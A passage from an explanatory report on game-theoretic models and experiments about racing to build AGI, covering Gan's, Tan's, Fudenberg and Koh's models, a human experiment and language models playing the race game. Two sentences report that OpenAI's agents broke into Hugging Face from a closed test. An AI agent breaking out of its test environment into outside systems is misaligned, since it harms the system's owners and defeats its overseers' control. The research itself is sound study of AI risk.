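| Three developers race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it creates | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
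| They decide separately, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule sets one pace | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Spending 0.06% of computing power on capability research still allows progress, because in this model each developer's computing power doubles every six months however slowly its research advances. By the end of the 69 months, 0.06% is more than the developer's entire supply at the start. A common rule that delayed the finish by no more than 12 months would reduce the risk less, leaving a 47% chance of catastrophe after 30 months.

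The developers couldn't reach the slow pace through promises alone. At that pace, another month of delay removes a hazard of only 0.25%, far below each developer's own hurdle for waiting, so each would gain by speeding up. A developer that slowed down alone would achieve only about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

Requiring more safety research helps, but less than limiting speed. If every developer devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the racers would raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. With better safety, another month of delay would reduce the danger by less, so each developer has less reason to slow down. Gan also expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments from September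 2026, will not slow the race, because each developer can still choose its own speed and has as much to gain from going faster.

### Adding developers

The hurdle rises with the number of developers, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and takes into account a smaller share of the total danger. With two developers, the hurdle is 5.0%. They use 11% of their computing power for capability research and finish after 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four developers, the hurdle is 10.6%, high enough that they race at the model's maximum speed. They finish in less than 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe.

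This comparison assumes that each new developer brings its own computing power without changing the industry's total danger at any given speed. It would be more natural to assume that each new developer adds danger of its own. Gan tried this too, and found that individual developers may slow down a little when there are more than three, but that the total danger still rises with each addition from one developer to five. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors also find that splitting an industry favours speed, although in their model the developers divide a fixed pool of resources.

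Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. Adding teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than caution. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 6, their formula gives a 2.1% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five. This exception matters little for policy, because it arises only where the danger is already small.

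### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that even with no limit on speed, both forces would disappear if every developer had to publish its capability findings immediately and completely, because all of them would then work from the same state of knowledge.

If developers had to publish their research, the contest would end because each discovery would bring every developer's finish forward by the same amount, so no one could get ahead. The hazard externality would also disappear. In an ordinary race with three developers, one that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the danger it creates. With publication, it would supply only a third of the shared research, so a push that would have brought its own finish forward by a month would bring everyone's forward by about ten days. Its benefit would shrink to a third, matching the share of the danger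 it counts, so its hurdle would fall to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule.

This result is about sharing findings, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public information applies to rivals that learn how close they are to each other but can't use each other's work. A leaderboard could therefore make a race more dangerous, even if publishing the methods behind the ranked systems would slow the race.

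Gan acknowledges that real publication would fall short of this ideal. If developers could wait six months before publishing, each discovery would still give them a six-month head start. They could also keep their best research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. Loss of control is the only catastrophe in the model, so it leaves out the help that published methods might give to someone misusing AI. Meanwhile, "frontier labs are disclosing less", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field.

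A narrower version may be easier to carry out. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that companies should have to use perhaps 25% of their computing power for safety research and publish the results, along with most of the code. A company that secretly used this computing power to make its AI more capable would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would then only have to check that the company had published its work, not judge whether each experiment counted as safety research.

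### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's main case are assumptions taken from *How to pace the US frontier*, where AI Futures Project offered them "for the sake of example", along with the figure of three companies. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose κ to produce that share.

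The 7.5% for the contest is therefore a remainder. At the assumed speed, a month is worth 8.3%, of which impatience and the hazard externality explain 0.75%, and the model attributes the rest to the prize. If developers hurry because they want revenue along the way, or because they think the danger is small, this attribution is wrong. The remainder also depends on the discount rate. If developers discounted the future at 1% a month instead of 0.25%, impatience and the externality would explain 3%, and the contest's part would shrink to about 5.3%.

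The share of the danger that comes from the contest also depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If developers first have to count all the danger they create, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the gap. The two shares average about 65%. They differ so much because the two forces multiply each other. The contest makes a month's head start worth 2.5% to a developer, and because the developer ignores two-thirds of the danger, the industry's hazard must fall by three times as much before the developer agrees to wait.

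The contest explains less of the gap if the race is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger part. If the chance is below about 12%, impatience and the externality are enough to make developers race at the assumed speed or faster, even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, although those surveys don't assume a full-speed race. Companies whose leaders hold such views could race this fast even if arriving first brought no advantage.

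The model's results also depend on whether extra time makes AI safer and on how long the race lasts. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, slowing down would only keep dangerous systems in use for longer, and full speed would be best even under a common rule. Gan fitted the speed of learning to another of the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, a 40% chance of catastrophe under strict safety regulation. If a full-speed race takes less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers settle at 50%, and with the original value they race at the highest possible speed.

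The finding that developers go faster than they would under a common rule is much more robust. It holds at both levels of danger and for full-speed races of 9 to 36 months, and the hazard externality would produce it even without a prize. In the main case, making developers count all the danger they create would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than half, even if the prize remained. The percentages describe an invented scenario, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how much a real agreement would reduce the risk.

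### Racing at an expected loss

In Gan's model, a developer that slows down removes at least some of the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region*, models two identical states that can't remove any of it. Both are about to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes the whole prize, but both would lose the same amount in a disaster.

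Suppose that two states can each deploy an AGI, which has a 50% chance of being safe whichever state deploys it. A state loses 10 by deploying. The first to deploy gains a prize worth 100 if the AGI is safe, but each state loses 200 if there is a disaster. The state that deploys first therefore expects 50 from the prize, −100 from the risk of disaster and −10 from deploying, which comes to −60. The state that lets its rival go first has no chance of the prize but faces the same risk of disaster, so it expects −100. Each would rather lose 60 than 100, so both try to deploy first.

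A worse disaster wouldn't stop the states from racing. If each state stood to lose 400 in a disaster, the first to deploy would expect −160 and the other −200, so going first would still be better by 40. The size of the disaster doesn't change this difference because it lowers both payoffs equally. In this example, going first is better than going second if the prize is worth more than 20. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 220 when the loss from a disaster is 200, or more than 420 when the loss is 400. Tan calls the range between 20 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible disaster gets worse.

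A state that thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to race. If it gives its own a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%, the advantage of going first rises from 40 to 70 when the harm from a disaster is set at 200, and to 90 when it is set at 400. The players most afraid of a disaster can therefore be the most eager to win. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified competing by pointing to the danger of leaving the field to others.

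The argument depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If both states could wait and get 0, each would prefer that to losing 60, and a state that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. Tan defends the assumption by saying the race is already under way. The result therefore agrees with RAND's model, in which a country also does better to accelerate if its rival does, however great the danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can pause and respond to each other, and find that a high enough hazard rules out endless racing.

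Tan also assumes that hurrying to beat the rival doesn't make a state's own AGI less safe than the rival's would be. Suppose a state could go first only by skipping tests, which would leave its AGI with a 30% chance of being safe, compared with 50% for its rival's. In the example above, the state would then do better to let the rival win if the loss from a disaster exceeded 100, so the size of the disaster matters again, this time as a reason not to race.

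Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the prize is as one-sided as Tan supposes. If they are right, and the loser still got 40% of the prize, both states would expect −80, and neither would gain by going first.

Tan draws two remedies from the same arithmetic. One is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, a share of about 48% would make the states wait until the prize was worth 420, which is when a planner who counted both states' losses would deploy. The other is to penalize only the state that deploys an unsafe AGI, because a penalty that falls on one side doesn't cancel out. To have the same effect, the penalty would have to be twice each state's loss from a disaster, and Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much money against a global catastrophe. Smaller penalties would still delay deployment somewhat, provided that each state set the money aside beforehand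 and lost it for deploying without an independent safety certificate.

Tan predicts that even a serious accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, because it would only make players expect greater harm, which cancels out when they compare racing with holding back. The race continued after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI's partial pause fits the prediction less well. A company certain that its rivals would go ahead regardless would have had little reason to pause, unless pausing helped it keep its researchers.

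## Repeated choices, patience and the end of the race

Tan's two states and the countries in RAND's first model act only once, so neither side can respond to what the other has done. AI developers choose their pace again with every budget, training run and release. If one developer speeds up, its rivals may do the same a few months later, and that prospect can be enough to hold it back. Repeated choices can therefore sustain restraint that would fail in a single round, but they work less well when the race may end soon.

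### The threat of retaliation

The two fishing captains each catch 10 tonnes a season if both set one net. If they share the bay every season, each can set one net until the other sets two, and then set two every season after that. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. A captain who breaks the agreement catches 12 tonnes that season but only 8 in every later one, so he gains 2 tonnes once and then loses 2 tonnes every season.

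Whether breaking the agreement benefits the captain depends on his discount rate. At 10% a season, the later losses are worth 20 tonnes today, ten times the immediate gain. The gain would outweigh them only at a discount rate above 100%. A larger gain would require more patience. If the second net brought in an extra 20 tonnes in the first season, the agreement would hold only at a discount rate of 10% or less. The threat is believable because a captain who expects the other to set two nets does best to set two himself.

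The general result is the folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future. If two players are patient enough and the game never ends, any pattern of play can be stable as long as it gives each player more, on average, than the worst the other could force on it. In the bay, a captain can always get 8 tonnes by setting two nets, so any arrangement that gives both captains an average of more than 8 can last. For example, they could set one net each, or take turns setting a second net, which gives each an average of 9 tonnes. Setting two nets each is also stable, and the theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes the captains will reach.

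Restraint depends on the threat of punishment in a later season. If both captains know that the bay will close after ten seasons, neither has a reason to hold back in the tenth. They will therefore both set two nets in the tenth season whatever happens in the ninth, so they have no reason to hold back in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier season. Fudenberg and Maskin note that people often seem to cooperate anyway when a game is long. One explanation they discuss is that if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other would return restraint for restraint even against its own interest, each can benefit from keeping the other's goodwill until near the end.

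AI developers don't know when their race will end, so restraint doesn't have to break down in this way. But an uncertain end has the same effect as impatience. If the captains discount at 10% and the bay might close for good after any season, their agreement holds only while the chance of closure each season is below 45%.

The arrival of AGI could undermine an agreement more than the closure of the bay does, because the closure leaves neither captain ahead. A developer that breaks an agreement is more likely to win the race, and once the race ends, its rivals can no longer punish it by speeding up. A court or government might still punish the developer if it remained subject to the law.

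### Restraint when AGI could arrive in any round

Abraham and colleagues add this kind of ending in their second model. In each round, both countries choose between the baseline and the accelerated pace. AGI then arrives with probability 1 − p, and the countries get the same payoffs as in the single-round model. With probability p, it doesn't arrive, and they collect an interim return from their less advanced AI and play another round. This return is C for each country if both hold back and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E.

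In the simplest version, each country picks a pace at the start and keeps it until AGI arrives. It can expect to collect the interim return p/(1 − p) times, which is nine times if p is 0.9 but only once if p is 0.5. Joint restraint is then stable if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

The bracket is what a country gains at the finish by accelerating alone. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma it was 16 − 10, or 6. The right side is how much more a country earns per round from joint restraint than from accelerating alone. If that difference is 2, the condition gives these results:

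| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Interim returns a country can expect | Left side | Is joint restraint stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 25% | 3 | 2 | On the boundary |
| 50% | 1 | 6 | No |

Players can therefore abandon restraint just because they come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AGI is near, even if the prize, the danger and the interim returns stay the same. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement see a slowdown as urgent because they believe AI will soon automate AI research, but the same belief may make each company less willing to start one.

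The example assumes that C is larger than F, which is doubtful for companies. It could be true if accelerating were very expensive, or if badly tested products drove customers away. But a company with better models than its rivals usually wins customers, so F is probably larger. If so, countries that face a prisoner's dilemma at the finish can't sustain restraint under fixed strategies, however distant AGI is.

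In the coordination game, a larger F reverses the effect of a near finish. With c at 25, a country that accelerates alone loses 9 at the finish. If it also earns 2 more per round by doing so, a 10% chance of AGI in each round gives it an expected 18 in extra interim returns, which outweighs the loss. At a 50% chance, it expects only 2 extra, so it holds back. A near finish undermines restraint when developers think the prize is worth the danger, but can strengthen it when they think the danger is greater. Abraham and colleagues also keep p constant, so accelerating changes who is likely to arrive first but not when AGI arrives.

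These fixed strategies leave out retaliation. Under a grim trigger strategy, both countries hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate until AGI arrives. If AGI is distant enough, this sustains restraint whenever C, the payoff from joint restraint before AGI arrives, is larger than D, the payoff from joint acceleration over the same period. A country can then be willing to hold back even if accelerating alone would give it a higher payoff in the current round.

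Whether a country keeps an agreement to hold back depends partly on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. Suppose that in each round that passes without AGI, each country gets 4 if both hold back, 2 if both accelerate, and 6 if it accelerates alone. As before, the extra chance at the prize is worth 16 and the shared danger takes away 10. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, each country loses 12 when joint restraint gives way permanently to joint acceleration, 10 from the danger and 2 from lower interim returns. Accelerating alone for one round first gains a country only 10, so breaking the agreement leaves it worse off. If the chance of arrival rises to 75%, the loss falls to about 10.7 and the gain from the head start rises to 13. The country then breaks the agreement, because AGI will probably arrive before its rival can respond.

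A round in this calculation is the time a rival needs to notice a breach and react, so quick detection can make up for the risk that the race ends soon. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a year, cutting the response time from a year to a month reduces the chance that AGI arrives before rivals respond to about 6%. With the same returns spread over twelve months, the side that breaches the agreement gains only 1.2 from its head start and loses 12.8 from the end of the agreement. Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment works only if countries can detect cheating, and that being able to verify each other's conduct matters even more in a repeated race than in a single choice.

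### Two companies with no finish line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race with no finish line. Two companies earn profits from the AI they already have, and only a disaster ends their competition. At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past progress.

A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's readiness, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies are at or below it. If the more capable company exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard can stay constant above the threshold or grow with the distance from it.

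If a company has capability A and its rival has capability B, the company's profits are proportional to e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. Because α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both companies always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a company that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but then stops or slows down to let its rival or the safety threshold catch up. Once both companies are at the threshold, they advance together at speed g, so there is no danger.

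If the discount rate r is 20% a year, α − β is 0.1 and the threshold rises at 0.4, companies that pace together increase their profits by 4% a year (0.4 × 0.1). Their discounted future profits are worth 1/(0.2 − 0.04), or 6.25 times their current annual profit. If they race, their profits grow by 10% a year, but a disaster could end them at any time. With a constant hazard of disaster, racing is worth 1/(0.1 + hazard) times current annual profit. Racing and pacing are worth the same when the hazard is 6% a year.

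If the hazard is below 6% a year, both companies earn more when they both race than when they both pace, so they would race even if they trusted each other completely and could see everything the other did. The conflict is then between the companies and the rest of society. A hazard of 5% a year adds up to a 39% chance of disaster within ten years, but racing would still be worth 6.67 to each company, compared with 6.25 for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that in a disaster a company loses only its own future profits. If companies also counted the harm to other people, they would choose to pace at a lower hazard. Otherwise, a government would have to limit their speed or make them pay for that harm.

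Above 6%, both companies prefer to pace but may still race. The upper boundary of this region depends on α itself. If α is 0.15 and β is 0.05, the boundary is (1 − g)α, or 9% a year.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Which patterns are stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 6.25 | 7.69 | Only racing |
| 8% a year | 6.25 | 5.56 | Racing and pacing |
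| 12% a year | 6.25 | 4.55 | Only pacing |

The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β), the hazard at which the companies are indifferent between racing together and pacing together. Below it, they prefer racing together, and a company that races alone does at least as well as if both raced, so pacing can't survive. The lone racer faces the same danger as in a joint race, since the danger depends on the leader, and its rival can't be further ahead.

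At the upper boundary, a leader begins to gain by slowing down even if its rival never does. If it slows to g at the threshold, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α a year but avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. A company without a lead can't do this, because its rival would still create the hazard.

In the middle region, the companies face RAND's coordination game, and neither can start a general slowdown alone if its rival is set on racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a company with a small lead slows down until a rival set on racing catches up, then races again, and ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows when rivals take more from each other. If α were 0.3 and β were 0.2, the lower boundary would still be 6%, but racing would remain stable up to 18%.

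In this version of the model, whenever both companies would gain by pacing from the threshold, there is a stable way to do it, so they don't face a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger can also support pacing in the middle region, but it doesn't make permanent pacing possible at any lower hazard. The favourable result depends on two equally placed companies that see each other's progress immediately, agree on the danger and have no final prize to seize.

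### How patience and delay change the result

If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect the boundaries. Impatient companies care less about both the extra growth from racing and the later profits a disaster would destroy, and the two effects cancel out. Patience matters if the danger builds up as the companies move further above the threshold. In the example, companies with a discount rate of 20% would prefer to pace if racing raised the yearly hazard by at least 1.2 percentage points each year. At a discount rate of 40%, the increase would have to be about 2.5 points a year.

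Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because companies give up less growth by staying safe. If the threshold rose at 0.7 instead of 0.4, they would prefer to pace at any constant hazard above 3%. Government funding for safety research could therefore encourage pacing without any rule on speed, provided the research raised the threshold.

Companies that have gone too far above the threshold may not return below it. The AI they have built remains dangerous during a pause, so they would still face the hazard while giving up growth. At a constant hazard of 8%, two tied companies in the example would pause only if safety could catch up within about 13 months. If it took longer, both would do better to keep racing. At a hazard of 20%, they would wait for up to about three years and nine months. An agreement to pace that comes too late might therefore fail, even though the same companies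 would have kept it earlier.

### Hidden progress

AI developers can see the models their rivals have released but not the ones still in testing. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a model and releasing it. Each company sees its rival's progress only when the model is released, which is also when profits and danger begin.

A company can now cheat before anyone notices. If both have promised to advance at 0.4 units of capability a year and one secretly goes at full speed, it gains a lead of 0.6 units for every year the breach goes undetected. Its rival can start racing after discovering the breach, but can't catch up if both then go at full speed. Hidden progress therefore brings back the prisoner's dilemma, in which two companies may both prefer to pace but be unable to keep a promise to do so.

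The longest delay an agreement can survive depends on the hazard and the intensity of competition. With α at 0.15 and β at 0.05, pacing is possible at a hazard of 6.5% only if the delay is shorter than about 13 months, while at 8% the delay can be up to six and a half years. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the limit at 8% is again about 13 months, because a lead takes more from the rival. Below a hazard of 6%, pacing isn't possible even with complete openness. Above the upper boundary, it is possible with any delay.

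These figures rest on the assumption that a model is harmless until its release. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a closed test, so unreleased systems can be dangerous too. This could make secret acceleration less attractive, since the company would face the danger before it earned anything from the new model. A hidden race could also end in disaster before the other company knew it had begun. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to independent evaluators working within the companies.

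The same two economists found in an earlier model that openness doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

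In this model, each of two companies advances until it stops for good, and the danger ends when both have stopped. A company learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If these delays are too long, both may race until a disaster happens, because a company that stops loses ground and its rival may not find out in time to stop too.

Stopping first can be worthwhile even if the rival is slow to notice. In the main example, racing is so dangerous that a disaster would occur after only a year on average, if the model's unit of time is a year. A safe stop would be worth ten times a company's current annual profit, and endless racing only 1.2 times. Stopping first is therefore worth the risk if the rival takes less than 15 years on average to notice, even though at 15 years the chance that it notices before a disaster is only about 6%. If the technology were less dangerous, the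 rival would have to notice sooner for stopping first to be worthwhile.

That calculation assumes that the rival will stop once it gets the news. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a rival that never stops, which could represent a developer that sees no danger. Two companies might agree to stop on the same day, but each could keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. Waiting for confirmation means a long exposure to danger if news travels slowly but only a short one if it travels fast, so when news is fast, both companies wait and neither stops.

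With the same hazard and only an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop, both companies always race to disaster when news takes an average of between about seven months and 2.3 years to arrive. They could agree to stop together if news were slower, while faster news would make stopping first worthwhile because a willing rival would follow soon enough. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if the companies hardly trust each other.

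### When knowing a rival's strength adds danger

Openness about how skilled the rivals are can also add danger, but in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues it does so only in a decisive race, where a small lead is very likely to win. They measure decisiveness with a number, m. A state that leads by some gap wins with a chance of

1/(1 + e^(−m × gap))

At m = 0, luck determines the winner. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning at m = 6 and an 88% chance at m = 20. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9 and skill ranges from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge of everyone's skill is safer than private knowledge below m = 6 and more dangerous above it.

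As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger comes from weak states when skill is private and from nearly equal states when it is public. When luck matters more, sacrificing a little safety adds less to a state's chance of winning. Evenly matched states that know each other's skill then quickly become more careful, while weak states that don't know their rivals' skill adjust more slowly.

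Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both dangers with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build more of its own. By 1961, the United States had learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. But when the Soviet Union publicly proved its progress by launching the satellite Sputnik in 1957, President Eisenhower sped up an American programme that he had not treated as urgent. The first American satellite followed four months later. These cases show that a race can speed up both when rivals lack accurate information and when they have it, but not which is more common.

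They also expect races to become more decisive near the end, and cite the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily to speed up its work. However, it had also entered the Second World War by then, which could explain the change equally well. If they are right about the final stages, public information about capabilities would become more dangerous at the same time as retaliation became less effective, because the race would be nearly over.

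The two bodies of work reach different conclusions about openness largely because they study different kinds of information. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states learn how strong their rivals are and choose a level of safety once, with no agreement to enforce. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, companies learn whether their rivals have sped up and can respond for as long as the competition lasts. Rivals without an agreement may be safer if they don't know how close the race is, but rivals that have promised not to speed up need to know whether the others are keeping the promise.

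An inspector could reduce the conflict between these two needs by confirming that each developer was within an agreed limit, without publishing how far below it each one was. But an agreement between rivals to limit their pace could bring them level, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader waits for the follower. If the agreement then broke down close to a decisive finish, the developers would know they were evenly matched, which is when Emery-Xu and colleagues expect them to cut safety most.

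## How people and AI models play the race in experiments

In formal models of the race, players respond to their payoffs. Researchers can test whether people do the same by having them play a race with known rules and paying them according to the result, as Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) did in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

Their game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which models a population of developers that race in pairs. Safe developers take one step per round, while unsafe developers take 1.5 but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Developers tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own, so a strategy can spread without anyone working out an equilibrium. This approach is called evolutionary game theory.

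When a large prize is close, two Unsafe developers share it just as two Safe ones would, but reach it 1.5 times as fast. Both would do better playing Safe if the risk of a setback were above 33%, but Unsafe play spreads whenever the risk is below 78%. This is because an Unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one, while a Safe developer wins half against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, Unsafe play wins three times as much, 1.5 times as fast, which gives it a 4.5 to 1 advantage that only a risk above 78% cancels out.

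Han and colleagues call the range between 33% and 78% the dilemma zone. Below that range, they find that safety rules would reduce welfare, but they count only the developers' own payoffs. If the prize is very distant, earnings along the way matter more and safer strategies can take over. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues later placed the developers in networks where some have more influence than others (*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, 2020).

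### The rules of the experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. 340 of them finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice. The table shows the points for one round, with the row player's points first.

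| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earns a player more points in each round, whatever the rival does. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, both players also earn more in the round if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe. The only reason to choose Safe is to reduce the risk of losing everything at the end of the race. The player with the most steps wins 100 points, or 50 in a tie, but may then lose all their points. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% cap, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time has a 30% chance of ending with nothing. A player who comes second always keeps the points from each round.

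The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onward, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine. The next table shows what players could expect to earn if they never changed their choice.

| Cap on the risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
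| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the 10% cap, Unsafe is better in every respect. At 60% and 90%, players who had to make the same choice every round would be in a coordination game. But they can switch, and a single Unsafe choice beats a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with a 90% cap, that choice carries a 10% risk of losing everything but raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99. So always playing Safe is not stable at any of the three caps. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that at 90% the stable one is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last choice. At 10% and 60%, stable play is Unsafe in every round.

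### What the participants did

People responded to the risk far less than this analysis implies. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, calculated how often players would choose Unsafe if more profitable strategies spread quickly through a population. Set against what participants did from the second round onward, the predictions look like this:

| Cap on the risk | Predicted Unsafe choices | Participants' Unsafe choices |
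|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play Safe more often at a 90% cap than at 60%, but the data did not support it. As a measure of their attitude to risk, participants first picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice did not predict how often they later chose Unsafe.

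The researchers added the 10% cap after seeing the early results. Participants chose Unsafe more often under this cap than under either higher cap, and the difference was statistically significant in simple comparisons. But 69% of the group with the 10% cap came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group with the 60% cap. The difference was no longer significant in an analysis that adjusted for participants' backgrounds and treated the choices within each pair as related.

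Fernández Domingos and Han could match the results with their evolutionary model only by assuming that payoffs barely affect which strategies spread and that players often switch strategies at random. The equations were poor at predicting how these people would act, though they may still describe the incentives correctly.

### Following the rival and falling behind

The two researchers found no support for their predictions, so they looked for patterns in how the races unfolded. They had not planned these analyses, so the results are better treated as hypotheses to test in another experiment.

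Participants tended to do what their rival had just done. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose it were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Those who began with Unsafe also chose it somewhat more often later. Fernández Domingos and Han describe this as early momentum, though some people may have preferred Unsafe from the start.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next. This result is barely significant in an analysis that includes first-round choices (p = 0.048, where the usual limit is 0.05) and not significant in one that leaves them out (p = 0.113). But after choosing Unsafe themselves, participants who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

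Even the link to the rival's last choice depends partly on the method. It was weaker in the statistical model the researchers had registered beforehand, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play. In that model, the link narrowly missed significance for participants who had just chosen Safe. The researchers also didn't control what rivals did, so they can't be sure that one player's choice caused the other's.

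### How far the results apply to companies

The prize of 100 points was worth £2, and the total bonus could not exceed £5. Choosing Unsafe instead of Safe earned about 3 pence more per round. The participants were 28 years old on average and played for a few minutes, without the advisers, investors or reputations that influence a chief executive. The 56% rate of Unsafe choices is therefore not an estimate of how often AI companies would cut corners on safety.

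A more serious difference is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied. At the 90% cap, someone who stayed half a step behind an always-Unsafe rival could expect about 17 points, compared with 7 for a tie. Losing would offer no such protection in a catastrophe that affected everyone.

This difference could make real companies either more or less careful. Adding the hazard externality to the experiment would give players another reason to choose Unsafe. But if coming second were no longer a comfort, players might be more willing to agree on restraint, which this game gave them no way to do. Han and colleagues found that sharing the setback didn't change the main results of their evolutionary model, but the experiment shows how far people can depart from that model.

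The experiment also had no comparison group of people who developed technology alone, so it can't show that competition made people take more risks. Participants may have chosen Unsafe mainly because it paid more in every round.

The tendency to follow a rival is the result most likely to apply elsewhere, because people often do the same in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments. If companies also behave this way, either a visible slowdown or a visible acceleration could spread. But companies, unlike the participants, often can't see what a rival has just done.

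### Language models in the same race

Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues had seven language models each play the two-player game against a copy of itself. Five of the seven come from their developers' smaller, cheaper lines. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
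| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models (Google) | 73–83% |

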